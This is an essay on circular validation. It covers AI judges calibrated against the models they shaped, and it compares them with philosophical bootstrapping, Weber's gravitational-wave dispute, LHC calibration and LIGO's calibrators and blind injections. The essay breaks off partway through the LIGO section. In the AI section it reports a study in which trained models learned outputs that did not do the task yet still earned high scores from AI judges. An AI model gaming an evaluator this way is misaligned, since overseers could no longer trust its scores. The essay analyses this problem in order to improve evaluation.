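# Circular validation when AI evaluators and AI systems are calibrated against each other

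## How two systems can validate each other and both be wrong

Circular validation means accepting an evaluator because it agrees with a system whose quality is known only through that evaluator or another like it. The problem is old in philosophy and experimental physics, and it now matters in practice in artificial intelligence because developers use language models to grade, train and audit other language models. A language model that scores or ranks the outputs of AI systems is called an AI judge. Chip Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* cites a 2023 industry report in which AI judges did 58 percent of the evaluations on one company's platform. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls AI judging the dominant way of evaluating language models. AI judges are appealing because they are fast and cheap. A judge can grade a book summary in seconds,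 while a person may have to read the book to grade it properly.

Suppose a company wants a model that answers medical questions accurately. It has a judge model score each answer from 0 to 9 for accuracy, but nobody has noticed that the judge adds two points to any answer that sounds certain. The company then trains a second model to raise those scores, and that model's average score rises from 5 to 8. Part of the increase comes from more accurate answers and part from a more certain tone, but the scores don't show how much comes from each. To check the judge, the company asks both models to pick the better answer in each of a thousand pairs. They make the same choice 95 percent of the time, so the company concludes that the judge is reliable.

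The company could have brought outside information into this loop at several points. Before training, it could have had doctors grade a few hundred answers and compared their grades with the judge's. During training, it could have mixed in questions with known answers. Afterwards, someone could have read what the second model wrote, and the final comparison could have used doctors' verdicts instead of the second model's. Because the company did none of this, every number it has came from the judge or from a model the judge had shaped. The 95 percent therefore mostly measures how well the training worked, and it could have been just as high if the judge had rewarded bad spelling.

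The company lacked ground truth, meaning the correct answer for an item, established without the evaluator under test. Ground truth is one kind of anchor, a reference whose correctness does not depend on the evaluator or the system it is checking. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a reference and correcting them, which requires an anchor. The company had not calibrated its evaluator, because the evaluator itself had produced the reference. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.) Evaluators that don't give scores can end up in the same loop. An automated auditor, an AI agent that invents test situations for another model and records that model's behavior, does so if its developers tune it until its findings match a judge's verdicts.

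Published experiments use parts of this arrangement, usually openly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a smaller judge model, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, to supply the training scores and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as an "external grader" of the results. Keeping the larger model out of the training is useful, but it is still a language model, and in one of the two set-ups it came from the same family as the judge.

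*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores. To check the judge, the three authors rated 150 responses by hand, without seeing its scores or knowing which model had written each response. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, the judge reached 0.786 against a human baseline of 0.807. It also seemed to rate some classes of response as less harmful than the people did, so the authors relied on it for relative changes over the course of training and not for absolute levels of harm. Three researchers rating the outputs of their own experiment is a limited check, but it gave them information about the judge that they could not have gotten from more judge scores.

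### The fuel gauge

Philosophers discuss the same loop with a simpler instrument, a fuel gauge. Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells it. Roxanne, a driver, has a fuel gauge that happens to be accurate, though she has no evidence that it is. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She then combines these into the belief that, on this occasion, the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full. She repeats this on many days with different readings, notes a match every time, and concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

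Each step looks sound because her eyesight is good, the gauge is in fact accurate, and induction is a reasonable way to generalise. Under reliabilism, she therefore seems justified in believing that the gauge is accurate. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and takes the result to count against reliabilism.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* gives the clearest account of what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. Before she looks at the gauge, she can predict that she will record a match, whatever the needle does. If the needle were stuck at half, she would believe the tank was half full and record another success. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it exactly. The investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows in advance that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will finish with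 justification for it. He thinks that, a few odd cases aside, no correct theory of justification can permit such an investigation.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If *G* is the hypothesis that the gauge works and *M* is the unbroken record of matches, then P(*M* | *G*) = P(*M* | not *G*) = 1, because Roxanne's method produces *M* whether or not the gauge works. Therefore P(*G* | *M*) = P(*G*), and after a year of readings she should be exactly as confident that the gauge works as she was on the first day.

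In Titelbaum's gas gauge example, Roxanne's brother has to drive the car or partly refill it each day so that the pattern of readings gives no clue about whether the gauge works. An ordinary driver would grow suspicious of a gauge that still read "full" after three hundred miles, but she would be relying on the odometer and her knowledge of engines, both of which are outside the gauge. A dipstick would check the fuel level more directly. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers who recommend the dipstick say very little about what makes it "independent", and the same problem arises whenever a developer checks one AI judge with another. Laboratories face a similar difficulty, the experimenters' regress, in which the best evidence that a new detector works is that it finds what a working detector ought to find.

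The position of the company with the medical model differs slightly from Roxanne's, because its agreement figure could have come out low. But a low figure would have suggested that the training hadn't worked, and would have been almost no evidence about whether the judge could recognise good medicine.

A serious reply is that some circular support is unavoidable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the window, another person has to look to check, and even a photograph has to be looked at. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" when any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that same source, and he thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. An argument from perception's track record is not logically circular,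 because its conclusion is not among its premises, but anyone who makes the argument already assumes in practice that perception is reliable. Alston argues that it can still justify its conclusion, provided that people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first having to justify the belief that perception is reliable.

Inquiry can never start if we must know that a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, but must also know that some of the information it provides is true before we can know that it is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion.

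Alston also acknowledges that an epistemically circular argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the source. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he observes that a believer in crystal balls can likewise say that if gazing is reliable, its track record will show it. The argument therefore does not help distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones.

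*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a language model's judgment of language-model output is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated evaluator can fix this. That seems right for a judge whose only support is more model output, but it goes too far as a claim about AI judges in general. In the experiment described above, the human ratings of 150 responses provided evidence about the judge. Alston's leniency does not extend to most AI judges, because they are not basic sources. Someone can check their verdicts by running the code, looking up the dose or asking a panel of doctors.

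The difficult case, which Huyen writes about, is when models outperform the experts who used to grade them. She advises testing whether the output does its job where possible, for instance by running a program against test cases. Where that isn't possible, an AI judge starts to look like a basic source, and the remark about crystal balls applies to it.

### Consistency without accuracy

People often trust evaluators too much because they are consistent. Reliability is how consistently an evaluator agrees with itself or with other evaluators, while validity is how well its verdicts track the property they are meant to measure. A judge that always chose the answer on the left would repeat its verdicts perfectly, even though it ignored that property. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models across about 541,000 judgments and found that two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated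 their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but were markedly biased by the order of the answers in each pair.

Raw agreement with people can also make a judge look better than it is, because some of that agreement is due to chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs with human verdicts, a judge that matches the human label 85 percent of the time has a kappa of only about 0.48.

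*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides validity into two measurable conditions. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged (with probability *S*), and it should change when an edit changes the correct verdict (with probability *R*). The judges were tested on scientific claims that may or may not overreach their evidence, so a typical edit that changes the correct verdict turns "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Across seven judges, at matched settings, *S* was 0.945 and *R* was 0.319, which means the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Chen and colleagues compare a judge that is consistent but insensitive to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. They also prove that neither number constrains the other, so we can't infer a judge's sensitivity from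 its consistency, however much its consistency improves.

If a model decides which edits change the correct verdict, the experiment tests a model against itself. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide, set a minimum level of agreement in advance, and used three separate model families to write, verify and judge the edits.

Human labels have faults too. In five public label sets, the same researchers found that a rule that used only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels when it saw both answers in a pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) put human evaluators through consistency tests designed for AI judges and found the evaluators fragile on complex tasks. An anchor can still work with some noise of this kind, but not if it has the same faults as the judge, for example if the annotators and the judge both reward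 length.

### Shared mistakes, drifting standards and standards by definition

Discussions of circular validation tend to run together situations that call for different remedies.

In a shared mistake, the evaluator and the system are wrong about the same thing from the outset, perhaps because both learned an outdated drug dose from the same web pages. This can happen without any optimisation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined errors in 18 models from six families and found statistically significant dependence between models. It focused on errors because even independent models agree when they are right, but they should make different mistakes. Adding related models as judges therefore provides less evidence than adding the same number of independent ones, and the remedy is a check developed from different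 sources.

An AI judge can track quality well on the outputs that exist when its developers test it, then become less reliable as other developers train systems against it and the outputs change. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained further models to score well with the smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the gold-standard judge's scores began to fall, which exposed the drift.

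With judges that did reason first, the gold-standard marks rose too. A small Llama model trained this way won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model had learned to produce answers that did not do the task but that AI judges still marked highly. Earlier tests of the judges had given little warning, because after fine-tuning the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold standard than they later did in training. A calibration done on earlier outputs may not hold for new ones, so the remedy here is to check the judge again after the optimisation. Scores can also change because the judge has changed. In Huyen's example, an application's coherence score rises from 90 to 92 percent, possibly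 because a colleague corrected a typo in the judge's instructions.

Some standards are correct by definition, as a metal cylinder kept near Paris once was for the kilogram. If a company decides that "passes review" means a score above 7 from one fixed version of one judge, the judge cannot be wrong about which answers pass, though the company can drop the definition if it stops being useful. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they named their gold standard. In their experiment, "good" meant a high mark from gpt-oss-120b, and the Llama model met that definition. It would be a mistake to quote the mark later as evidence that the model writes well.

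AI agents carry out long tasks and often grade their own progress, and their developers can move between all of these in a single run. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes that the evaluator should grade signals recorded in external systems and ignore the agent's own account. If the agent cannot write to those records, they can contradict both the agent and its grader. Roxanne's notebook could never contradict her gauge. The question for any evaluator, in a physics laboratory or an AI company, is what could have shown it to be wrong.

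## Joseph Weber's gravitational wave claims and the dispute over calibration

In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, reported evidence that he had detected gravitational waves. General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off these waves, much as accelerating electric charges give off light, but nobody had detected one before. Other physicists therefore had no proven detector to compare with Weber's and no known wave to test it with. By 1975 nearly all of them had decided he was wrong, and historians and philosophers still argue about how much of that decision rested on evidence.

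### The bars and the coincidences

Gravity is so weak that its waves barely disturb anything. Logan noted in a 1973 progress report on the search that a hydrogen atom held together only by gravity would have a radius of about 10¹³ light years. Weber's detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a ton, and a passing wave should make them vibrate very slightly. One of them was 153 cm long and 96 cm across. According to Feiten's seminar notes on the episode, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, crystals on the bar turned its vibration into an electrical signal, while a vacuum, a wire suspension and a stack of lead and rubber disks shielded it from ordinary shaking.

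Heat alone keeps such a bar vibrating, so a single jump in its output means little. Weber therefore ran bars in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, about 1,000 km apart, and looked for jumps that came at the same moment. Physics Today (1969) reported 17 significant two-detector coincidences in 81 days.

Weber had a good way to estimate how many coincidences happened by chance. Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973) recorded the outputs of both detectors on tape every tenth of a second and had a computer list the times at which each one crossed a threshold. They counted the matches, then shifted one record against the other and counted again. A gravitational wave crosses 1,000 km in a few thousandths of a second, so it cannot produce a match between readings taken half a minute apart. The shifted counts therefore gave the rate of accidental matches. The claimed signal was the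 number of matches at zero delay minus the number expected by chance.

According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Weber's rate of detections was about a thousand times what physicists expected from general relativity. Weber had also reported that the events followed a 24-hour cycle that matched the times when his antenna pointed at the center of the galaxy. James Levine, who built a detector at IBM with Richard Garwin, later said that this pattern did most to persuade him and others to try the experiment themselves. The pattern later disappeared, and it should have been a 12-hour cycle anyway, because the earth does not block gravitational waves.

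Attempts to repeat Weber's result failed. Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Garwin and Levine had found no signals in 18 days and that Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs had found none in three months. Franklin counts six experiments that looked for the waves without success. Weber's own critics found fault with five of them, and Weber criticised all six. He complained, for example, that IBM's first bar had a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector.

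### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, interviewed the physicists during the dispute. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that they were caught in a circle, which he named the experimenters' regress. To find out whether gravitational waves were reaching the earth in detectable amounts, they needed a good detector. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but they could not know the correct result without already knowing whether the waves were there. Someone who believed in the waves could therefore take Garwin's null result as proof of a poor detector, and someone who did not could say the same of Weber's coincidences.

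Experimenters usually avoid this circle because they agree in advance about what a working instrument does. Collins contrasts Weber's bars with a type of gas laser that was very hard to build, even for people who had already built one. Nobody argued about whether a finished laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. There was no comparable test for Weber's bars. Godin and Gingras, in *The experimenters' regress* (2002), regard Collins's argument as a replay of the ancient debate about scepticism, and it does have the same form as the problem of the criterion.

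Collins asked the physicists how they decided whose experiment to believe. They mentioned the experimenter's honesty, personality and record of failures, the size of his laboratory, the prestige of his university and his nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish which findings were valid. As Feiten points out, this doesn't follow, because scientists may use gossip alongside scientific criteria, or because it is quicker. The interviews still show that in the early 1970s the physicists didn't think the published technical arguments were enough. One admitted to Collins that he could not pick Weber's experiment apart as carefully as he would have liked.

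### Electrostatic pulses

Some of Weber's critics tried to escape the circle by calibrating their detectors. They gave the bar a brief electrostatic push of known energy and checked whether their equipment registered it. The push was a surrogate signal, a known artificial input that stands in for whatever the instrument is supposed to detect. The critics eventually persuaded Weber to calibrate his detector too.

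The results depended on how each group processed its data. Two numbers describe the vibration of a bar at its resonant frequency, *x* = *p* cos *φ* and *y* = *p* sin *φ*, where *p* is the amplitude and *φ* the phase. If we plot them as a point, heat makes the point wander at random, and a sudden push moves it by a step in some direction. Weber used a non-linear "energy" algorithm, which measured changes in *x*² + *y*². His critics preferred a linear "amplitude" algorithm, which measured the squared length of the step, (Δ*x*)² + (Δ*y*)².

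Suppose the point is at (10, 0) and a push moves it by one unit. A push directly outward, to (11, 0), raises *x*² + *y*² from 100 to 121. A sideways push, to (10, 1), raises it only to 101, and random jostling would easily hide a change that small. The linear algorithm gives 1 in both cases, so it should be better at finding short pushes, which can come in any direction.

The calibrations confirmed this. Weber's critics could detect the pulses with the linear algorithm. According to Franklin, Weber could not detect them with his own algorithm, and neither could the critics when they tried it. Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses, the kind most physicists expected gravitational waves to produce.

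Weber answered that real waves had a different shape. In a second exchange of letters with Garwin, printed in Physics Today as *More on gravity waves* (1975), he reported that his group had run both algorithms side by side for two and a half months and had found more events with the energy algorithm. His student Gustave Rydbeck suggested that this was because the pulses were longer than Garwin thought and their frequency swept across the range to which the bar responded. Such a pulse would move the point along a spiral, which usually has some outward motion that the energy algorithm can detect.

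This explanation is possible, but Weber's evidence for it was circular. He inferred the shape of the waves from the events his algorithm had found, but the dispute was about whether those events were waves at all. If they came from noise or from a fault in the analysis, the energy algorithm could still have produced more of them. The idea that the pulses were long could be tested in other ways, and Franklin describes several attempts. Critics ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and found nothing. The British physicist Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none. Kafka and Schnupp, who had made their experiment as much like Weber's as they could, used both the linear algorithm and a close approximation to Weber's, and found no hint of a common influence on their two detectors with either.

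Collins argues that calibration assumes the surrogate and the unknown signal have nearly the same effect on the instrument. Usually nobody notices this assumption, but in a dispute like Weber's an opponent can reject it. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept electrostatic pulses as a fair test. Once he had accepted them, he could no longer easily say that his detector was better, and he had to argue about the shape of the waves instead. Collins concludes that calibration ended the argument by limiting how people could interpret the results, and that the test alone could not have done so. A developer who tests an AI judge by inserting errors into good answers makes a similar assumption, that the judge will respond to these errors as it would to the errors models make on their own.

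One physicist objected to the pulses because a push on one end of a bar is not the same as a wave acting on all of it. He tried to calibrate his own detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar, and Joel Sinsky had already calibrated one of Weber's detectors gravitationally. Collins replies that Weber could have refused these tests as well, since a heavy object moving near the detector pulls on it through ordinary Newtonian attraction, which also differs from a wave from a distant star.

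These objections concern separate parts of the experiment. Where the push lands affects how much energy a wave of a given strength would deliver to the bar. Once the bar is moving, the electronics receive only *x* and *y* as they change over time, so a short push on one end and a short wave that produced the same step would give the software the same input. The pulses were therefore good evidence about the electronics and the software, as long as the waves were short. They were much weaker evidence about how strongly a wave would act on the bar, for which physicists had to rely on general relativity and the mechanics of solids.

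Weber had raised a doubt of this kind in 1970. He suggested that a bar might contain stored energy that a wave could release, which would make the bar far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever and his colleagues tested the idea in 1973 by injecting pulses too weak to detect unless the bar amplified them, and in two months it never did. They also injected trains of five equal pulses. If the pulses were releasing stored energy, the first should have used some of it up and left less for the last, but all five came out about the same size. This ruled out amplification of artificial pulses. Weber could still have argued that only real waves release the energy, but he would have needed a reason to think so.

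### The programming error and the four-hour gap

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, answered Collins in 1994. He argued that physicists had rejected Weber's claim through reasoned judgment, even though they had no formal rule to follow. His argument relied partly on calibration, but much of it was based on mistakes in Weber's analysis. Garwin had described these mistakes in a letter printed with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974).

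David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester, found the first mistake in the program that counted coincidences. The program divided the tapes into records of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second intervals. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program matched that crossing with the other bar's next one, whenever it came, and gave both the same time. Using a tape that covered four days of the data Weber had published in 1973, Douglass showed that this error had created nearly all of the tape's "real" coincidences. Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber maintained that the tape still gave eight events a day after the correction, and in 1975 he published a new graph for the same four days with an excess of 5.7 standard deviations. He said that three independent scientists had checked the computing.

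Weber's second mistake was to match readings taken four hours apart. He had compared a Maryland tape with one from Douglass's detector in Rochester and told several international meetings that he had found an excess of coincidences, at 2.6 standard deviations. *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland* (Lee and Weber, 1974) probably describes this comparison, with 391 coincidences in a week against 338 expected by chance. But one laboratory had set its clock to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, so the matched readings were too far apart in time for the same gravitational wave to have caused both.

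An excess of 2.6 standard deviations occurs by chance about once in 200 tries, so the clock error does not prove that the 1969 coincidences were spurious. The error was still a fair test of Weber's procedure, because nobody had planned it and the true excess was certainly zero. Weber replied that he had never claimed the Rochester comparison as a positive result in a journal or at a meeting. He added that, after all known corrections, the excess was larger than the one he had first reported.

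Garwin suspected that Weber had, perhaps unintentionally, adjusted his analysis until it produced a signal. Levine showed how easily this could happen using two streams of random numbers. He divided them into 40 segments, allowed himself three possible thresholds for each stream, and for each segment kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences at zero delay. This produced 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of about six standard deviations in data that contained no signal. Levine's test showed that selection could create a false excess, but it could not establish that Weber had selected his results this way. In 1976 Weber and his colleagues published results for a range of thresholds, with an excess at every setting, from 2.1 to more than 4 standard deviations.

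Levine's other simulation concerned timing. Weber's equipment included a filter that would spread any sudden movement of the bar over several tenths of a second, yet the published excess fell within a single tenth. Garwin concluded that the coincidences could not have come from gravitational waves. Weber needed longer pulses to explain the calibration results, but these would presumably have spread the excess out even more. Weber replied that he had answered the timing question in a conference paper.

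The arguments about the program, the clocks and the thresholds don't depend on a surrogate. The critics could read a program, compare two clocks and count coincidences between random numbers without knowing what a gravitational wave does to a bar or whether any were reaching the earth. This evidence did break the regress. We can find out how often a detector reports a signal when there cannot be one, which gives us a way to judge it without already knowing the correct result, something Collins's circle suggests we cannot do. *Calibrating Chromatography* describes a similar escape in chemistry. In the early twentieth century, Mikhail Tswett established that his new method of separating plant pigments was reliable for chlorophyll by appealing to facts that other chemists already accepted.

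Discrediting Weber's detections was easier than showing that there had been nothing to detect. The critics' failure to detect waves counts as evidence against them only if their detectors would have registered them, and to establish that, the critics had to judge that their calibration pulses were similar enough to gravitational waves. How similar the pulses had to be depends on the conclusion being drawn. Even a modest difference in shape could reverse the ranking of two algorithms, so Weber's point about longer pulses was reasonable to raise.

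A rough resemblance is enough if the aim is only to rule out the large number of waves that Weber reported. Suppose that seven waves arrive each day, close to the rate Weber reported in 1973, and that a detector registers each one with probability *ε*. The chance of registering none in *T* days is about e^(−7*εT*). Over the 18 days of Garwin and Levine's first run, a detector that caught only one wave in twenty would have missed them all about once in 500 tries. This calculation ignores noise and assumes a constant rate of waves. But it means that Weber could explain the null result only if the waves almost never registered on other people's bars, and he also had to explain why bars very like his own had missed them.

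The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives Franklin's side of the argument and stresses that the critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. These exchanges protected them against the kind of programming error Weber had made, but less so against a mistaken belief about gravitational waves that they all shared. Agreement among six laboratories that calibrated with similar pulses does not amount to six separate confirmations that the pulses were a good surrogate for gravitational waves.

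### Where Collins and Franklin ended up

Collins objected that Franklin "appears to think" Collins had called Weber's critics irrational and replication impossible. "I argue neither," he wrote. He claimed that the negative results did not force anyone to conclude that Weber was wrong, because the critics' experiments might have been the poor ones. In his account, Garwin attacked Weber so forcefully that other physicists began to treat the scattered negative results as decisive. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting that they had looked and found nothing "would have just sunk without trace." Douglass told Inside Science that at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974, Garwin offered not to give his talk if either Douglass or Weber would stand up and admit to being in error. Neither did, so Garwin gave the talk.

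Events after 1975 give Collins some support. Weber's 1976 paper addressed the charge that he had tuned his thresholds. In a 1977 letter, he said that he had stopped taking a direct part in the data analysis and that his group had added false signals to the data to check that it could find them. The teams that run modern detectors also test them with secret signals. Franklin found that other scientists cited the two publications seven times between 1977 and 1981 and that nobody tried to answer them. He takes this to mean that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Physicists had stopped weighing his evidence and were relying on their opinion of him.

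That may be reasonable. Almassi (2009), in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, argues that the dispute was both social and evidential, and that reasons for trusting or distrusting a scientist can themselves be evidence. A scientist who has matched readings taken four hours apart gives others a reason to be careful with his next result. Nationality and laboratory size are much worse reasons, and Collins's interviews contain both the better and the worse kinds.

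In 2016 Franklin and Collins wrote a chapter together, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*. They agree there that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and say they no longer disagree about deep principles of knowledge. They still differ over method, since Collins relies on interviews and Franklin largely on published papers, and over what some of the physicists intended. Their agreement settles much of the old dispute but leaves open how similar a surrogate must be.

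### Calibration at the Large Hadron Collider

The philosopher Slobodan Perović has tested both positions against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Franklin's defence of calibration requires it to be separate from the result, with physicists checking the instrument on a phenomenon they understand before using it to study one they don't. Perović argues that calibration and result are systematically entangled at the collider, because physicists calibrate the detectors partly with the collisions they are studying.

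The top quark, a very heavy particle, is a good example. It almost always decays into a W boson and a bottom quark, and the W boson often decays into two lighter quarks. Each quark produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles whose energy the detector measures imperfectly. Physicists know from many other measurements that the W boson's mass is about 80 GeV. If the pairs of jets from W bosons give an average mass of 78.4 GeV, the detector is measuring their energies about 2 percent too low. Physicists can correct for this and use the corrected energies to measure the top quark's mass, in some cases from the same events. Bachacou and Van Mulders estimated in *The top quark as a calibration tool at the LHC* that top quark events could fix the energy scale of jets to about 1 percent. Physicists are still working on this problem. *Getting to the top of jet calibration* (2026), from ATLAS, one of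 the LHC's main experiments, describes precise jet measurements as vital for measuring the top quark's mass.

Perović concludes that empiricists such as Franklin must abandon the idea that calibration is always independent of the outcome. He does not think this helps Collins, because he considers the regress too crude a picture of how calibration and measurement are related. The W boson example supports both points. The top quark events are used for both calibration and measurement, but the mass of the W boson is measured independently of them, and the mass calculated from the jets could differ from it. Weber had no independent value to check against when he inferred the shape of his waves from his own detections.

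Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), gives a more general reason why calibration need not be circular. Calibration relies on earlier procedures and on assumptions that physicists adopt provisionally and may have to revise because of later results. How well this works depends on whether an experiment can produce such results. Bachacou and Van Mulders also propose using top quark events to measure how well the detector identifies jets from bottom quarks, to within about 5 percent, assuming that every top quark decays into a W boson and a bottom quark. This assumption is safe for most purposes, but physicists testing whether top quarks sometimes decay in another way would have to calibrate their detector differently.

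## How LIGO tests its detectors with known and secret signals

In September 2015, physicists detected a gravitational wave for the first time, using the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO). One is in Hanford, Washington, and the other is about 3,000 km away in Livingston, Louisiana. Like Weber and his critics, LIGO's builders had no known wave to test their detectors with, so they relied on artificial signals. Some were small, precisely known pushes on the mirrors, and others were fake waves that a few colleagues secretly added to the data.

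### From a passing wave to a strain reading

Each LIGO detector has two 4 km arms at right angles, with a heavy mirror hanging at the end of each. A laser beam splits in two, travels along both arms, bounces off the mirrors and recombines. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, which changes how the beams overlap and therefore how bright the recombined light is. Physicists report the size of this effect as strain, the change in the difference between the arms' lengths divided by the length of one arm. The first wave they detected had a peak strain of about 10⁻²¹, which over 4 km is a change of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

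The brightness of the light does not give the strain directly. The interferometer works only if the mirrors stay almost exactly in place, so a control system keeps pushing them back and cancels much of the motion that a wave causes. To recover the strain, physicists use a model of how the whole instrument, control system included, responds at each frequency. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2026), in *GW240925 and GW250207*, a paper by the teams that run LIGO and its partner detectors, express the error in this model as a factor

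η(*f*) = [1 + δ*A*(*f*)] e^(*i*δ*φ*(*f*))

and multiply the reported strain by η to correct it. Here δ*A* corrects the size of the reading at frequency *f*, and δ*φ* corrects its phase, meaning how far it is shifted within a cycle. An error in size carries straight over into the astronomy. A wave weakens in proportion to the distance it has travelled, so if a detector overstated every strain by 20 percent, astronomers would place the sources about 17 percent too close.

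### The photon calibrator

To find the error in the model, physicists move a mirror by a known amount and see what the detector reports. They do this with a photon calibrator, a second laser that shines on the mirror at the end of an arm. Light carries momentum, so a reflected beam of power *P* pushes the mirror with a force of 2*P*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. If the power rises and falls with amplitude *P* at frequency *f*, a mirror of mass *m* swings by approximately

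*x* = 2*P* / [*mc*(2π*f*)²].

For a 40 kg mirror, one watt at 100 Hz gives a swing of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres.

Physicists can easily measure the mass and the frequency. The laser's power is harder to measure, and *The Advanced LIGO Photon Calibrators* (2016) reports it as the largest source of uncertainty. To address this uncertainty, the observatories now use two portable power sensors, which Bhattacharjee, Grimaud and colleagues describe in *Improved accuracy of the reference photon calibration standards* (2026). During the observing run of May 2023 to November 2025, the sensors travelled between the observatories and the national standards laboratories of the United States (NIST) and Germany (PTB). Both laboratories calibrated the sensors, and LIGO and its Italian partner Virgo compared them with their own reference sensors. A documented chain of calibrations and comparisons like this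 makes a measurement traceable.

The two laboratories agreed to within their stated uncertainties of about 0.2 percent. The uncertainty of the observatories' reference sensors fell from 0.32 percent to almost a third of that. *Calibration of the Advanced LIGO detectors* (2016) reports uncertainties at the time of the first detection of 0.5 percent for the NIST step alone and about 0.8 percent for the mirror's movement. The strain is less certain than the laser power because it also depends on the model of the instrument. In the recent run, Abac and colleagues put the Livingston detector's uncertainty at no more than about 2 percent in size and 2 degrees in phase.

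Before an earlier run, comparing sensors exposed a disagreement of about 4 percent between LIGO and Virgo, which the teams then removed. The latest measurements scatter more than the known uncertainties can explain, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that unknown systematic errors remain at both of the laboratories where the sensors were compared. One way to look for such errors is to use a calibrator that doesn't rely on light. Virgo has developed a "Newtonian" calibrator that pulls on a mirror with the gravity of rotating masses, much as one physicist in Weber's time tried to calibrate his bar. Mistakes in measuring laser power don't affect this calibrator, so a disagreement between it and the laser calibrator would reveal an error in at least one of them.

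Like the electrostatic pulses, the photon calibrator produces a surrogate signal, but Weber would have found it harder to object to this signal's shape. LIGO's calibrators use lasers to push the mirrors at frequencies from 20 Hz to 2 kHz. As long as a detector responds linearly, physicists can use its responses to steady oscillations to work out how it would respond to a wave of any shape in that frequency range. They still have to assume that a gravitational wave moves the mirrors as general relativity predicts, which the calibrators cannot test.

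### The Big Dog

Pushing on a mirror tests the instrument, but not the people and software that decide whether a reading is a discovery. To test those, LIGO and Virgo used blind injections, fake signals that a few chosen members added without telling the analysts. The analysts had agreed to this in advance. They knew that the run from July 2009 to October 2010 might contain one fake signal, several or none, and that the answer was in an envelope that would stay shut until they finished their searches.

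The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes a strong signal detected on September 16, 2010, within a minute or so of its arrival. The signal had the rising "chirp" that two stars or black holes should produce as they spiral together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The scientists on duty alerted robotic telescopes and an X-ray satellite, but preliminary analysis of the images found no afterglow. Over the following months, the analysts estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They also looked for a fault that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and found none. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection. A separate committee reviewed the work, and the members voted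 unanimously that it was good enough to publish.

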